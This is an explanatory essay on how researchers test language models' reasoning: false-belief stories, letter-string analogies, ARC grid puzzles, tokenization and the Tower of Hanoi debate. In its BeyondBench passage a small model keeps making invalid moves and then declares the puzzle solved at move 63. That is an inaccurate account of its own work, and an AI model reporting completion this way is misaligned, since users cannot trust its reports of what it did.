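Rivière's team consider the most telling stories to be those in which the character was away and the sentence says "goes to get". The object's real location favours the wrong answer, and the sentence has no "thinks" to counter this. Averaged over pretraining, the 13-billion model got only 30% of these right and the 7-billion model 28%, whereas guessing would have got half. The models usually named the place where the object really was, as a three-year-old does with Maxi's chocolate. This is more informative than a score of 50%, because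 it shows that the models had picked up a fact about the scene but gave it as the answer to a question about the character.

Late in its pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improved on these stories and finished slightly above chance. At about the same time, it got worse at "thinks" stories in which the character had watched the move. In both cases its answers shifted towards the original place, so some of the apparent progress may be a general shift towards that answer, regardless of what the character saw.

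A preference of this kind cancels out if one asks how much more often a model names the original place when the character was away than when the character was watching. In Kouwenhoven's results, the 13-billion model named it in 94% of "thinks" stories with an absent character and 81% of those with a watching one, a difference of 13 percentage points. The same subtraction gives these figures for all four sizes:

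| Last sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |
| "goes to get" | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |

On this measure, a model that relied only on what the character saw would score 100, and one that ignored it would score 0. People would score about 65 across both kinds of sentence, and the best of Trott's models about 49.

These figures illustrate a half-formed ability. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers depend on what the character saw only when the sentence says "thinks". With "goes to get", it names the real location almost every time, so an evaluator who used only that wording would find almost no sign of the ability. The 13-billion-parameter model responds to what the character saw with both wordings, but its strong reaction to "thinks" hides most of the difference. Neither model simply understands some stories and guesses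 on others, as one might expect at this stage.

The figures are also relevant to the criticism that the false-belief test is doubtful even for people. Rivière and colleagues take no strong position on whether it measures theory of mind. They use it to measure sensitivity to mental states, meaning whether answers change with what a character is likely to know. The extra demands that Bloom and German describe could hide this sensitivity but can't easily create it, since both versions of a story make nearly the same demands. Trott and colleagues found statistically reliable sensitivity in 14 of their 41 models, always in the right direction. With only 12 underlying stories, they may have missed weaker effects in other models.

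Sensitivity doesn't show that a model has an idea of belief. The model might have learned only that characters who leave the room go back to the original place. Adding a third location, as in Fabricius's experiment, would help, because a model that has only learned to avoid the true location after "thinks" should sometimes name a place that never held the wine.

### Facts before beliefs

The order in which a model acquires abilities is another kind of evidence. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on the BLiMP grammar sentence pairs very early in training and kept that score, while its false-belief score took much longer to rise above chance and then fluctuated. Their paper is inconsistent about how much longer, since the figures in the main text imply 250 times as much training and those in the appendix imply about 12 times.

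Rivière and colleagues looked for intermediate steps by adding to the stories incomplete sentences that tested only facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The 13-billion-parameter model learned to say where the object was at the start and end before it improved on beliefs, and it was more accurate about the locations. It also learned to name the person who had moved the object.

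This order is consistent with real understanding but is not strong evidence for it. We would expect a model that works out beliefs from the facts of the scene to learn those facts first. If it had answered belief questions correctly before it could say where the object was, a shortcut would have been the obvious explanation. But models may just learn easier things first, and repeating a location that the story states is easier than working out what somebody believes. The difference between matched stories is better evidence, because it shows that what the character saw affects the answer.

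The model also had gaps that don't fit a neat sequence. It could not reliably name the person who had put the object in its original place, and tended to name the person who moved it later. To check whether the wording caused this bias, Rivière's team used "put" for both actions, and the bias remained. They find this odd in a model that can answer questions about the first person's beliefs, since those beliefs depend on who did what. However, a model might be able to answer those questions just by knowing who was away during the move, which is explicit in the story.

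Its errors about the character who moves the object are harder to excuse. Marta put the wine in the fridge, so she knows where it is in every version of the story. But when the last sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model gave "garage" the higher probability. It also gave a higher probability to Marta going to the garage when David had missed the move, although what David saw has no bearing on what Marta knows. In 2023, Ullman found much the same problem in GPT-3.5, using a story in which a man moves a cat from a basket to a box. The model gave a 99% probability that the man "thinks" the cat is in the basket, but only 54% that he "will look" there.

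Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals and children. For the 13-billion model, the evidence is mixed. Its answers depend on what David saw, and it learned the facts of the scene first, but it confuses what David knows with what Marta knows. A system that kept a separate record of each character's beliefs shouldn't make that mistake, even when the question is awkwardly worded.

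## Analogy puzzles in letters and coloured grids

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. A more literal solver might say pqrd, replacing the last letter with d. Douglas Hofstadter devised these letter-string problems to study how people recognise that two changes are alike. The problems have no strictly correct answer, but people mostly agree on the best one.

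In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 university students. Some asked the solver to replace a letter with the next one in the alphabet, delete a repeated letter or sort a jumbled sequence. Harder ones added a complication, such as a second string that ran backwards or used numbers. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and Webb's team concluded that it appeared to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

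But the alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West proposed a control in *Response* (2023). They began each problem with the alphabet in a random order and told the solver to use that order instead.

### Scrambled alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this control. They created 28 alphabets in which between 2 and 20 letters had changed places, and others made of symbols. They tested three OpenAI models and 263 people. The table shows the share of correct answers across all alphabets, including the ordinary one.

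| Solver | No twist | One twist | Two twists | Three twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

On problems with no twist, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The first column understates this difference because symbol problems made up 14% of people's answers and only 2% of the models'. People were less robust on harder problems, and with one twist their scores also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters.

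Lewis and Mitchell also varied Webb's digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one entry missing. Webb's team had always left the bottom-right entry blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine tries. Even so, moving the blank may have added a task demand for a system that works by continuing text, because the missing digit was no longer the next thing to write.

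Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, which still scored 79%, so unfamiliar symbols are not a problem in themselves. The symbols had no order, so these versions left out patterns in which the digits increase. The models' trouble with the made-up alphabets may therefore have had to do with order.

### One scrambled problem, step by step

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled problems also test counting. To solve one, they argued, a model must convert letters into positions in a list, and language models are known to count badly. One of their problems uses Hodel and West's alphabet, written here in groups of five letters:

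xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to?

1. Compare the first two strings. The first three letters stay the same, and v becomes m.
2. Find v and m in the alphabet. They are the 16th and 18th letters, so the last letter has moved on two places.
3. Find f, which is the 7th letter. Two places on is the 9th letter, t.
4. Keep the first three letters and replace the last one. The answer is k w b t.

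The ordinary alphabet is no help here. In it, m comes nine letters before v, and there is no letter nine places before f.

Webb's team gave problems like this to GPT-4 and to 196 people. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people when it had to answer directly, but about as well when it could write and run code. It used the code to look up the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to. It did equally well with a second, newly made alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

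With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems. Its mistakes also suggest that it had trouble counting. In ten of the problems it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, and it got nine wrong. Of these ten, it used code to measure the gap only in the one it got right.

However, Webb's team told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the steps rather than from the ability to count. Testing a third version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

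### Is counting part of the ability?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. In the example, a person can put a finger on v, skip g and land on m, then start from f, skip z and land on t. They say the solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, which is what they wanted to test. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems so that arithmetic would play no part. GPT-4's code changes the task by turning "b f z t becomes b f z n" into "6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10", a familiar kind of number puzzle.

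Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to Webb's team. People also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but they can look back at the alphabet, so this demand may hardly affect them.

Both sides are partly right, because "counting" refers to two abilities. A solver could see how two changes correspond and still miscount how far m is from v, so measuring a distance is separate from drawing the analogy. But a solver who can't find the next letter in a given order hasn't understood the rule "replace the last letter with the next one". The counting objection is therefore reasonable for problems with steps of two, like the example, but much weaker for steps of one, which Lewis and Mitchell used in their simplest problems.

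They also tested the models on single steps. When asked for the letter after a given letter in a made-up alphabet, GPT-4 was always right, and for the letter before, it was right at least 97% of the time. If each problem took five such steps, each with a 97% chance of success, GPT-4 should have solved about 86% of the problems (0.97⁵). It solved only 45% of the simplest ones, so finding neighbouring letters was probably not its main difficulty. This calculation assumes that a step is as easy inside a problem as alone, which may not be true for a model that has to answer at once. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on single steps, which may explain more of their failures.

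*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested each rule separately. A typical problem showed d changing to c and asked what h should become. The models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. With symbols, they could still repeat an item, but they had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Moving back one place takes hardly any counting, so this result supports Lewis and Mitchell, although each rule had only five trials.

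Marking each letter of an answer separately can also show what a score for whole answers would hide. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a small model called Gemma was given two examples of changes like "b c d becomes a c d", where the first letter is replaced by the one before it in the alphabet. It then gave the right first letter in only 23.6% of problems, but the right last letter in all of them. In other problems in the study, the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet. Gemma left the last letter unchanged here, so it seems to have recognised which rule applied but usually failed to find the previous letter.

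Better experiments could separate the two explanations. Each experiment below uses a made-up alphabet and lets the model write out its steps but not run code.

| Experiment | If counting is the obstacle | If seeing the analogy is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Print each letter's position beside it | Scores rise to the human level | Scores stay low |
| Use problems in which order doesn't matter, such as deleting a repeated letter | Scores are as high as with the ordinary alphabet | Scores are lower than with the ordinary alphabet |
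| Ask for a letter's neighbours, then set a problem that needs only those | The model passes both or fails both | The model passes the first and fails the second |

Lewis and Mitchell's check is close to the third experiment, and GPT-4's results fit the right-hand column. But GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any steps, so it may have identified the analogy but been unable to work out the answer. On current evidence, difficulty with counting explains some of the models' failures on scrambled alphabets, but probably not all of them.

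### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A solver may find the correct rule in a letter-string problem but still answer wrongly, or reach the right answer through a rule that nobody intended. Researchers can check for both by asking the solver to state its rule. Mitchell's group did this with coloured grids based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% on one set of these puzzles. People had averaged 64% on another set.

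To find out whether such models used the ideas that the puzzles were meant to test, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, turned to an easier collection called ConceptARC. It has 480 puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into three kinds:

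- **Intended:** the rule uses the idea that the puzzle was designed to test.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits the examples but relies on some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

This sorting takes judgment. When four researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85%. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

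The models usually receive ARC puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest of them. This gave the right answer, as it would for an invented row coded 3, 5, 8, where each digit appears once and the second smallest, 5, is in the middle. If the row were 3, 8, 5, the rule would still give 5, but the middle colour would be 8. Someone looking at colours could not have used this rule, because colours have no numerical order.

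The next table gives results for models that could run code. The rows for the intended rule include puzzles where the grid was wrong. For the digit versions, these figures combine the study's results for right and wrong grids.

| Measure | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: right grid | 76% | 55% | 60% | not tested |
| Digits: intended rule | 57% | 57% | 46% | not tested |
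| Digits: share of right grids with the intended rule | 73% | 80% | 72% | not tested |
| Images: right grid | 29% | 7% | 6% | 73% |
| Images: intended rule | 40% | 14% | 24% | not known |
| Images: share of right grids with the intended rule | 70% | 58% | 79% | 91% |

When the grids were written as digits, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but about 27% of those grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Judging o3 or Gemini by their grids alone would overestimate how often they found the intended rule. Claude, however, stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the correct grid.

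The human figure of 91% is uncertain because it leaves out the 19% of right answers for which the person gave no rule or an unclear one. The human share would be 74%, about the same as the models', if all of those answers came from shortcuts, and 93% if none did. The true figure is probably nearer 93%, since a vague description is not in itself a sign of a shortcut.

People saw pictures while the models received digits, but that doesn't seem to account for the whole difference between them. When o3 received images instead, its share was still only 70%, though some of its unintended rules may have come from misreading the image.

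A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that a model's output grid matched its stated rule in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was right. The stated rules are therefore useful evidence of how a model solved a puzzle, although a match doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid.

A rule is not inferior just because people wouldn't think of it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by whether it works across a wide range of cases, and Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules wrong. The best test would use new puzzles where the intended and unintended rules give different answers, like the row 3, 8, 5.

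The researchers tried something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, and on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 15%. A solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels should have done equally well with symbols, unless strings of punctuation are harder for a model to read. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the original puzzles with symbols, so number shortcuts can't explain most of its success on them.

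### Right rule, wrong picture

With images, by contrast, the grid scores underestimated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 6%. The other two models also found the rule more often than they produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. These errors affected about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's.

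If the test is meant to measure whether a model can find the rule, then seeing the grid accurately is a task demand, and Gemini's image score underestimates its ability by a factor of four. Running Python reduced this problem for o3, raising its image score from 6% to 29%, probably because it let the model use image-processing software. But if the test is meant to measure whether a model can solve visual puzzles, these models were bad at it.

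Claude's score on the digit version without code rose from 60% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids written in the wrong format. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell uses this ConceptARC study to illustrate both scores that are too generous and scores that are too harsh.

### The ARC tests in 2026

The best models have since scored above 90% on both sets of grid puzzles. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December four teams passed 85% in a contest on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

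ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. People could solve all the games. The leading models scored below 1% at first, but by December the best score was 100%.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
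| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | not reported | 100% |

These percentages measure how efficiently a model played, not how many games it solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a person needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1%. At launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players. Somebody who solved a level in 20 actions when that player took 10 would get 25%, so "people 100%, models below 1%" compared two different measures.

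The early models really were poor at the games, though. The contest's organisers reviewed 160 replays for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model learned what a particular action did but formed a false idea of how the whole game worked.

The last two columns of the table raise the same difficulty as counting did. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. GPT-6 Astra could carry forward notes it chose in the standard set-up, but it still did much better when it kept its full reasoning, scoring 98.0% instead of 17.5% at a low reasoning setting.

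ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with only its notes, and that a shared set-up allows a fair comparison between companies. For a comparison with people, letting the model keep its reasoning between moves seems fairer, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software written for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible, because with software made for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

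GPT-6 Astra's results show that a current model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from limited experience. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not succeeding by trying everything. In the standard set-up, its notes recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact shorthand, which is some evidence that it had built a working model of the game.

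It is less clear how far this ability extends. ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Practice may also explain part of the progress, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

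A high score on the original grid puzzles proves even less about general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned from ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles with two attempts at each, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It may have learned real regularities in the grids, but it couldn't have learned about anything else. Beger and colleagues analysed the rules given by models from 2025, so their results don't show whether the models with near-perfect scores in 2026 used the intended ideas. Asking the newer models for their rules, and replacing the digits with symbols, would help show this.

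## Letter counting, long sums and the Tower of Hanoi

Some models that misread a coloured grid could still state its rule. Language models can misread text too, because they don't receive letters or digits one by one. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives the model a code number for each. It may cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". If someone asks how many r's the word contains, the model gets three code numbers that don't show the letters in each piece. It can answer only if it has learned the spelling from other text.

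Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that miscounting the r's is more like a limit of perception than a limit of thought. That explains why the question is hard, but it doesn't show that the model could count the letters if it had access to them. An evaluator can test this by putting spaces between the letters, so that each one gets its own token. If the model then answers correctly, it was having trouble reading the letters. If it still fails, it has some other difficulty, perhaps with counting itself. Difficulty with counting may also have held models back on scrambled alphabets.

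### Long sums

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, ran a control of this kind with numbers. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people put in commas starting from the right. The two methods cut 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 in different places:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
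| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

In the bottom row, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups beside it, such as 302 + 529 = 831. In the top row, 830 + 352 is 1182, and adding the 1 carried from the next groups gives 1183. The first group of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 goes at the start of the next group.

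Singh and Strouse gave the models eight worked examples and then 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well in GPT-3.5, so the benefit didn't come from the familiar look of commas. Nor did it come from having more tokens, since extra spaces and separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help.

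The mistakes also fit this explanation. On a larger set of sums grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both numbers being added. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit is the one that falls into the next group, like the 3 in the example. The number of carries in a sum made little difference.

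A person who knew how to add would also make mistakes if the numbers were lined up on the left. GPT-3.5 could correct the layout itself. When the worked examples showed it how to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. So the model had access to the digits, but it needed to rewrite the sum to add accurately, much as a person might copy a badly laid-out sum into columns.

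*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares such failures to those of the dogs distracted by a moving container. The sums are stronger evidence of hidden ability, because regrouping the digits led directly to right answers. The problem is also avoidable, since the first two generations of Llama models and the 2023 Mistral models split numbers into single digits. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

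### Answering at once

A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token because the text passes once through a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more successive steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to answer before it has finished. Writing down an intermediate result helps because the model can read it back and use all its layers again for the next step. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but can with pen and paper.

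In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number beside it, and asked for the total of the numbers for a series of words. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the model that writes out its reasoning first, completed more than 100.

Writing out steps is also a skill, though, so this comparison changes two things at once. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model called Huginn that can do extra computation without writing out steps. Two layers take in the text, four middle layers run in a loop, and two more produce the next token. The text goes through 8 layers with one pass through the loop, and 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers with 32 passes.

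Millière and Rathkopf describe a sentence in which someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and Huginn had to fill in what was too big. After a few passes, the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but with more passes the correct answer, "glow sticks", became more probable. They conclude that the model had the ability all along and only needed more computation to use it.

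One sentence is weak evidence for this. On the whole collection of such sentences, Huginn scored 49% with one pass and 59% with 32, when guessing would have scored 50%. Its results on school mathematics problems are more convincing:

| Text used in training | Score with 1 pass | Score with 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 180 billion tokens | 0% | 9% |
| 800 billion tokens | 0% | 35% |

An evaluator who allowed only one pass would have concluded that the model learned no mathematics between these two checkpoints. But Geiping's team trained Huginn with an average of about 32 passes, so a one-pass test stops it much earlier than usual.

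The mathematics scores also come from tests in which the model could write out its steps, so extra passes don't replace written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's loop. Letting the model write out its steps helped much more than adding passes.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

The argument over how much a model has to write grew much more intense in 2025 because of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

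To move n disks, a player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top of it. If the smaller stack takes M moves, the full one takes 2M + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that get harder with more pieces. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to list every move without running code, and a simulator checked each move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

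The reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Beyond that point the models wrote less reasoning, although most were far below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee's team concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

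### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blames the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit. The limit would not explain a failure at eight disks, which take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's explanation is that models stop early to keep their answers short, and in another person's replication one model wrote that it was doing so.

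Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper by leaving out puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointing out that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that breaks the rules that early hasn't merely stopped to save space, so the length of the list probably explains few of the failures at seven or eight disks.

Lawsen was right that some versions of the river-crossing puzzle were impossible. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the original study counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Shojaee's team removed them, and added that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

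Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. These can be solved by repeating a simple pattern for 197 crossings, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. A model can handle a long list of moves if they follow such a pattern. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs, with a three-seat boat.

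Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and in a few trials they nearly always got it right. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare using one to solving a calculus problem with software when the teacher wants to see whether the student understands calculus. An evaluator could test whether a model knows more than the program's text by asking it to adapt the program to start with the disks scattered over all three pegs, where the usual version fails.

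### How small errors add up

A sudden drop in scores can also come from rare mistakes. Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p and one mistake ruins the attempt. It will complete n disks with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
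| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | under 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right looks competent with 7 disks and incompetent with 12, although its ability is the same. The table also shows why progress can look slow on this test. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver that makes a tenth as many mistakes per move can handle only about three more disks at the same success rate.

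But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, it got about 99.83% of moves right. At that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but it almost never did. Its mistakes must have become more frequent in larger puzzles.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors become more frequent as a task goes on. In one experiment, models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with no planted mistakes, accuracy had fallen by turn 100, so length matters too. Planted mistakes didn't affect models that reasoned before answering, so this effect can't easily explain the failures of the reasoning models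 Apple tested.

### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer is probably not the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

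Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had far more success in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the solution method, the previous move and the current position. The researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one move had three more votes than any other. The system completed the puzzle without error.

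Voting is very effective against random errors. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and the wrong answers all agree, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead first is about (0.001 ÷ 0.999)³, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, that leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error. In an earlier check, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong in both runs, so the model's mistakes seemed to be mostly random.

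This success is compatible with Gemini's failure because Meyerson's team supplied the method, asked for less at a time and corrected mistakes by voting. Their result shows that even a small model can nearly always apply a given rule to a given position, but not that it could have worked out the rule or kept track of the position by itself.

Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes consistently. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such mistakes in another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. When GPT-5.2 gave one move at a time, with a vote on each move, it solved the puzzle 96% of the time with 16 checkers on each side but never with 15. In a few positions in the smaller puzzle, the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting favoured the wrong move.

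These difficult positions varied from model to model. At positions where GPT-5.2's first answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it write out the next eight moves, and they combined the results of several such attempts. With this method, the model solved both puzzle sizes every time. Looking ahead can expose a bad move because the moves after it stop making sense. Splitting a task into the smallest possible steps removes that check, so asking for less at each step can make some problems harder.

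### Is reliable execution part of understanding?

Shojaee and colleagues think that following a given method should be easier than finding one, and that a model that can't follow one therefore has a basic weakness. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that failing at execution doesn't show that a model can't reason.

Putting the method in the prompt did not help the models, which fits either view. If they already knew the method, as the programs they wrote suggest, telling them again would make no difference. Shojaee's team therefore repeated the experiment with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less well known, and again saw no improvement, so at least some of the trouble was probably in carrying out the steps.

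Someone who can explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi may still lose their place at move 400, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand it. But a pupil who can recite the rules of long division and still gets most divisions wrong doesn't understand long division. Understanding a procedure plausibly requires getting the next step right from nearly any position and noticing when a step has broken the rules, though it doesn't require completing a thousand steps without a mistake.

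By that standard, GPT-4.1 mini did well on the first requirement, at least when it was given the method. GPT-5.2's repeated mistakes with the checkers look more like an incomplete understanding of the procedure, but they stopped when it wrote out more moves, so it must have understood at least part of it.

*BeyondBench* (2025) reports a much weaker performance by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a seven-disk puzzle. The model listed 22 correct moves and then put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps and wrote at move 63 that all the disks were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. The model was evidently not checking its moves against the rules, which is a more serious fault than losing count. Its correct opening may have come from solutions in its training text.

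Newer models can carry out many more steps. In Sinha's test with the words and numbers, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single answer in 2025, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Length was still a problem for open models in September 2026, when *Staying on Task* (2026) tested them on simple jobs that require working through every item in a long text. The accuracy of the best one, a DeepSeek model, fell from 91% at about 4,000 tokens to 55% at 128,000.

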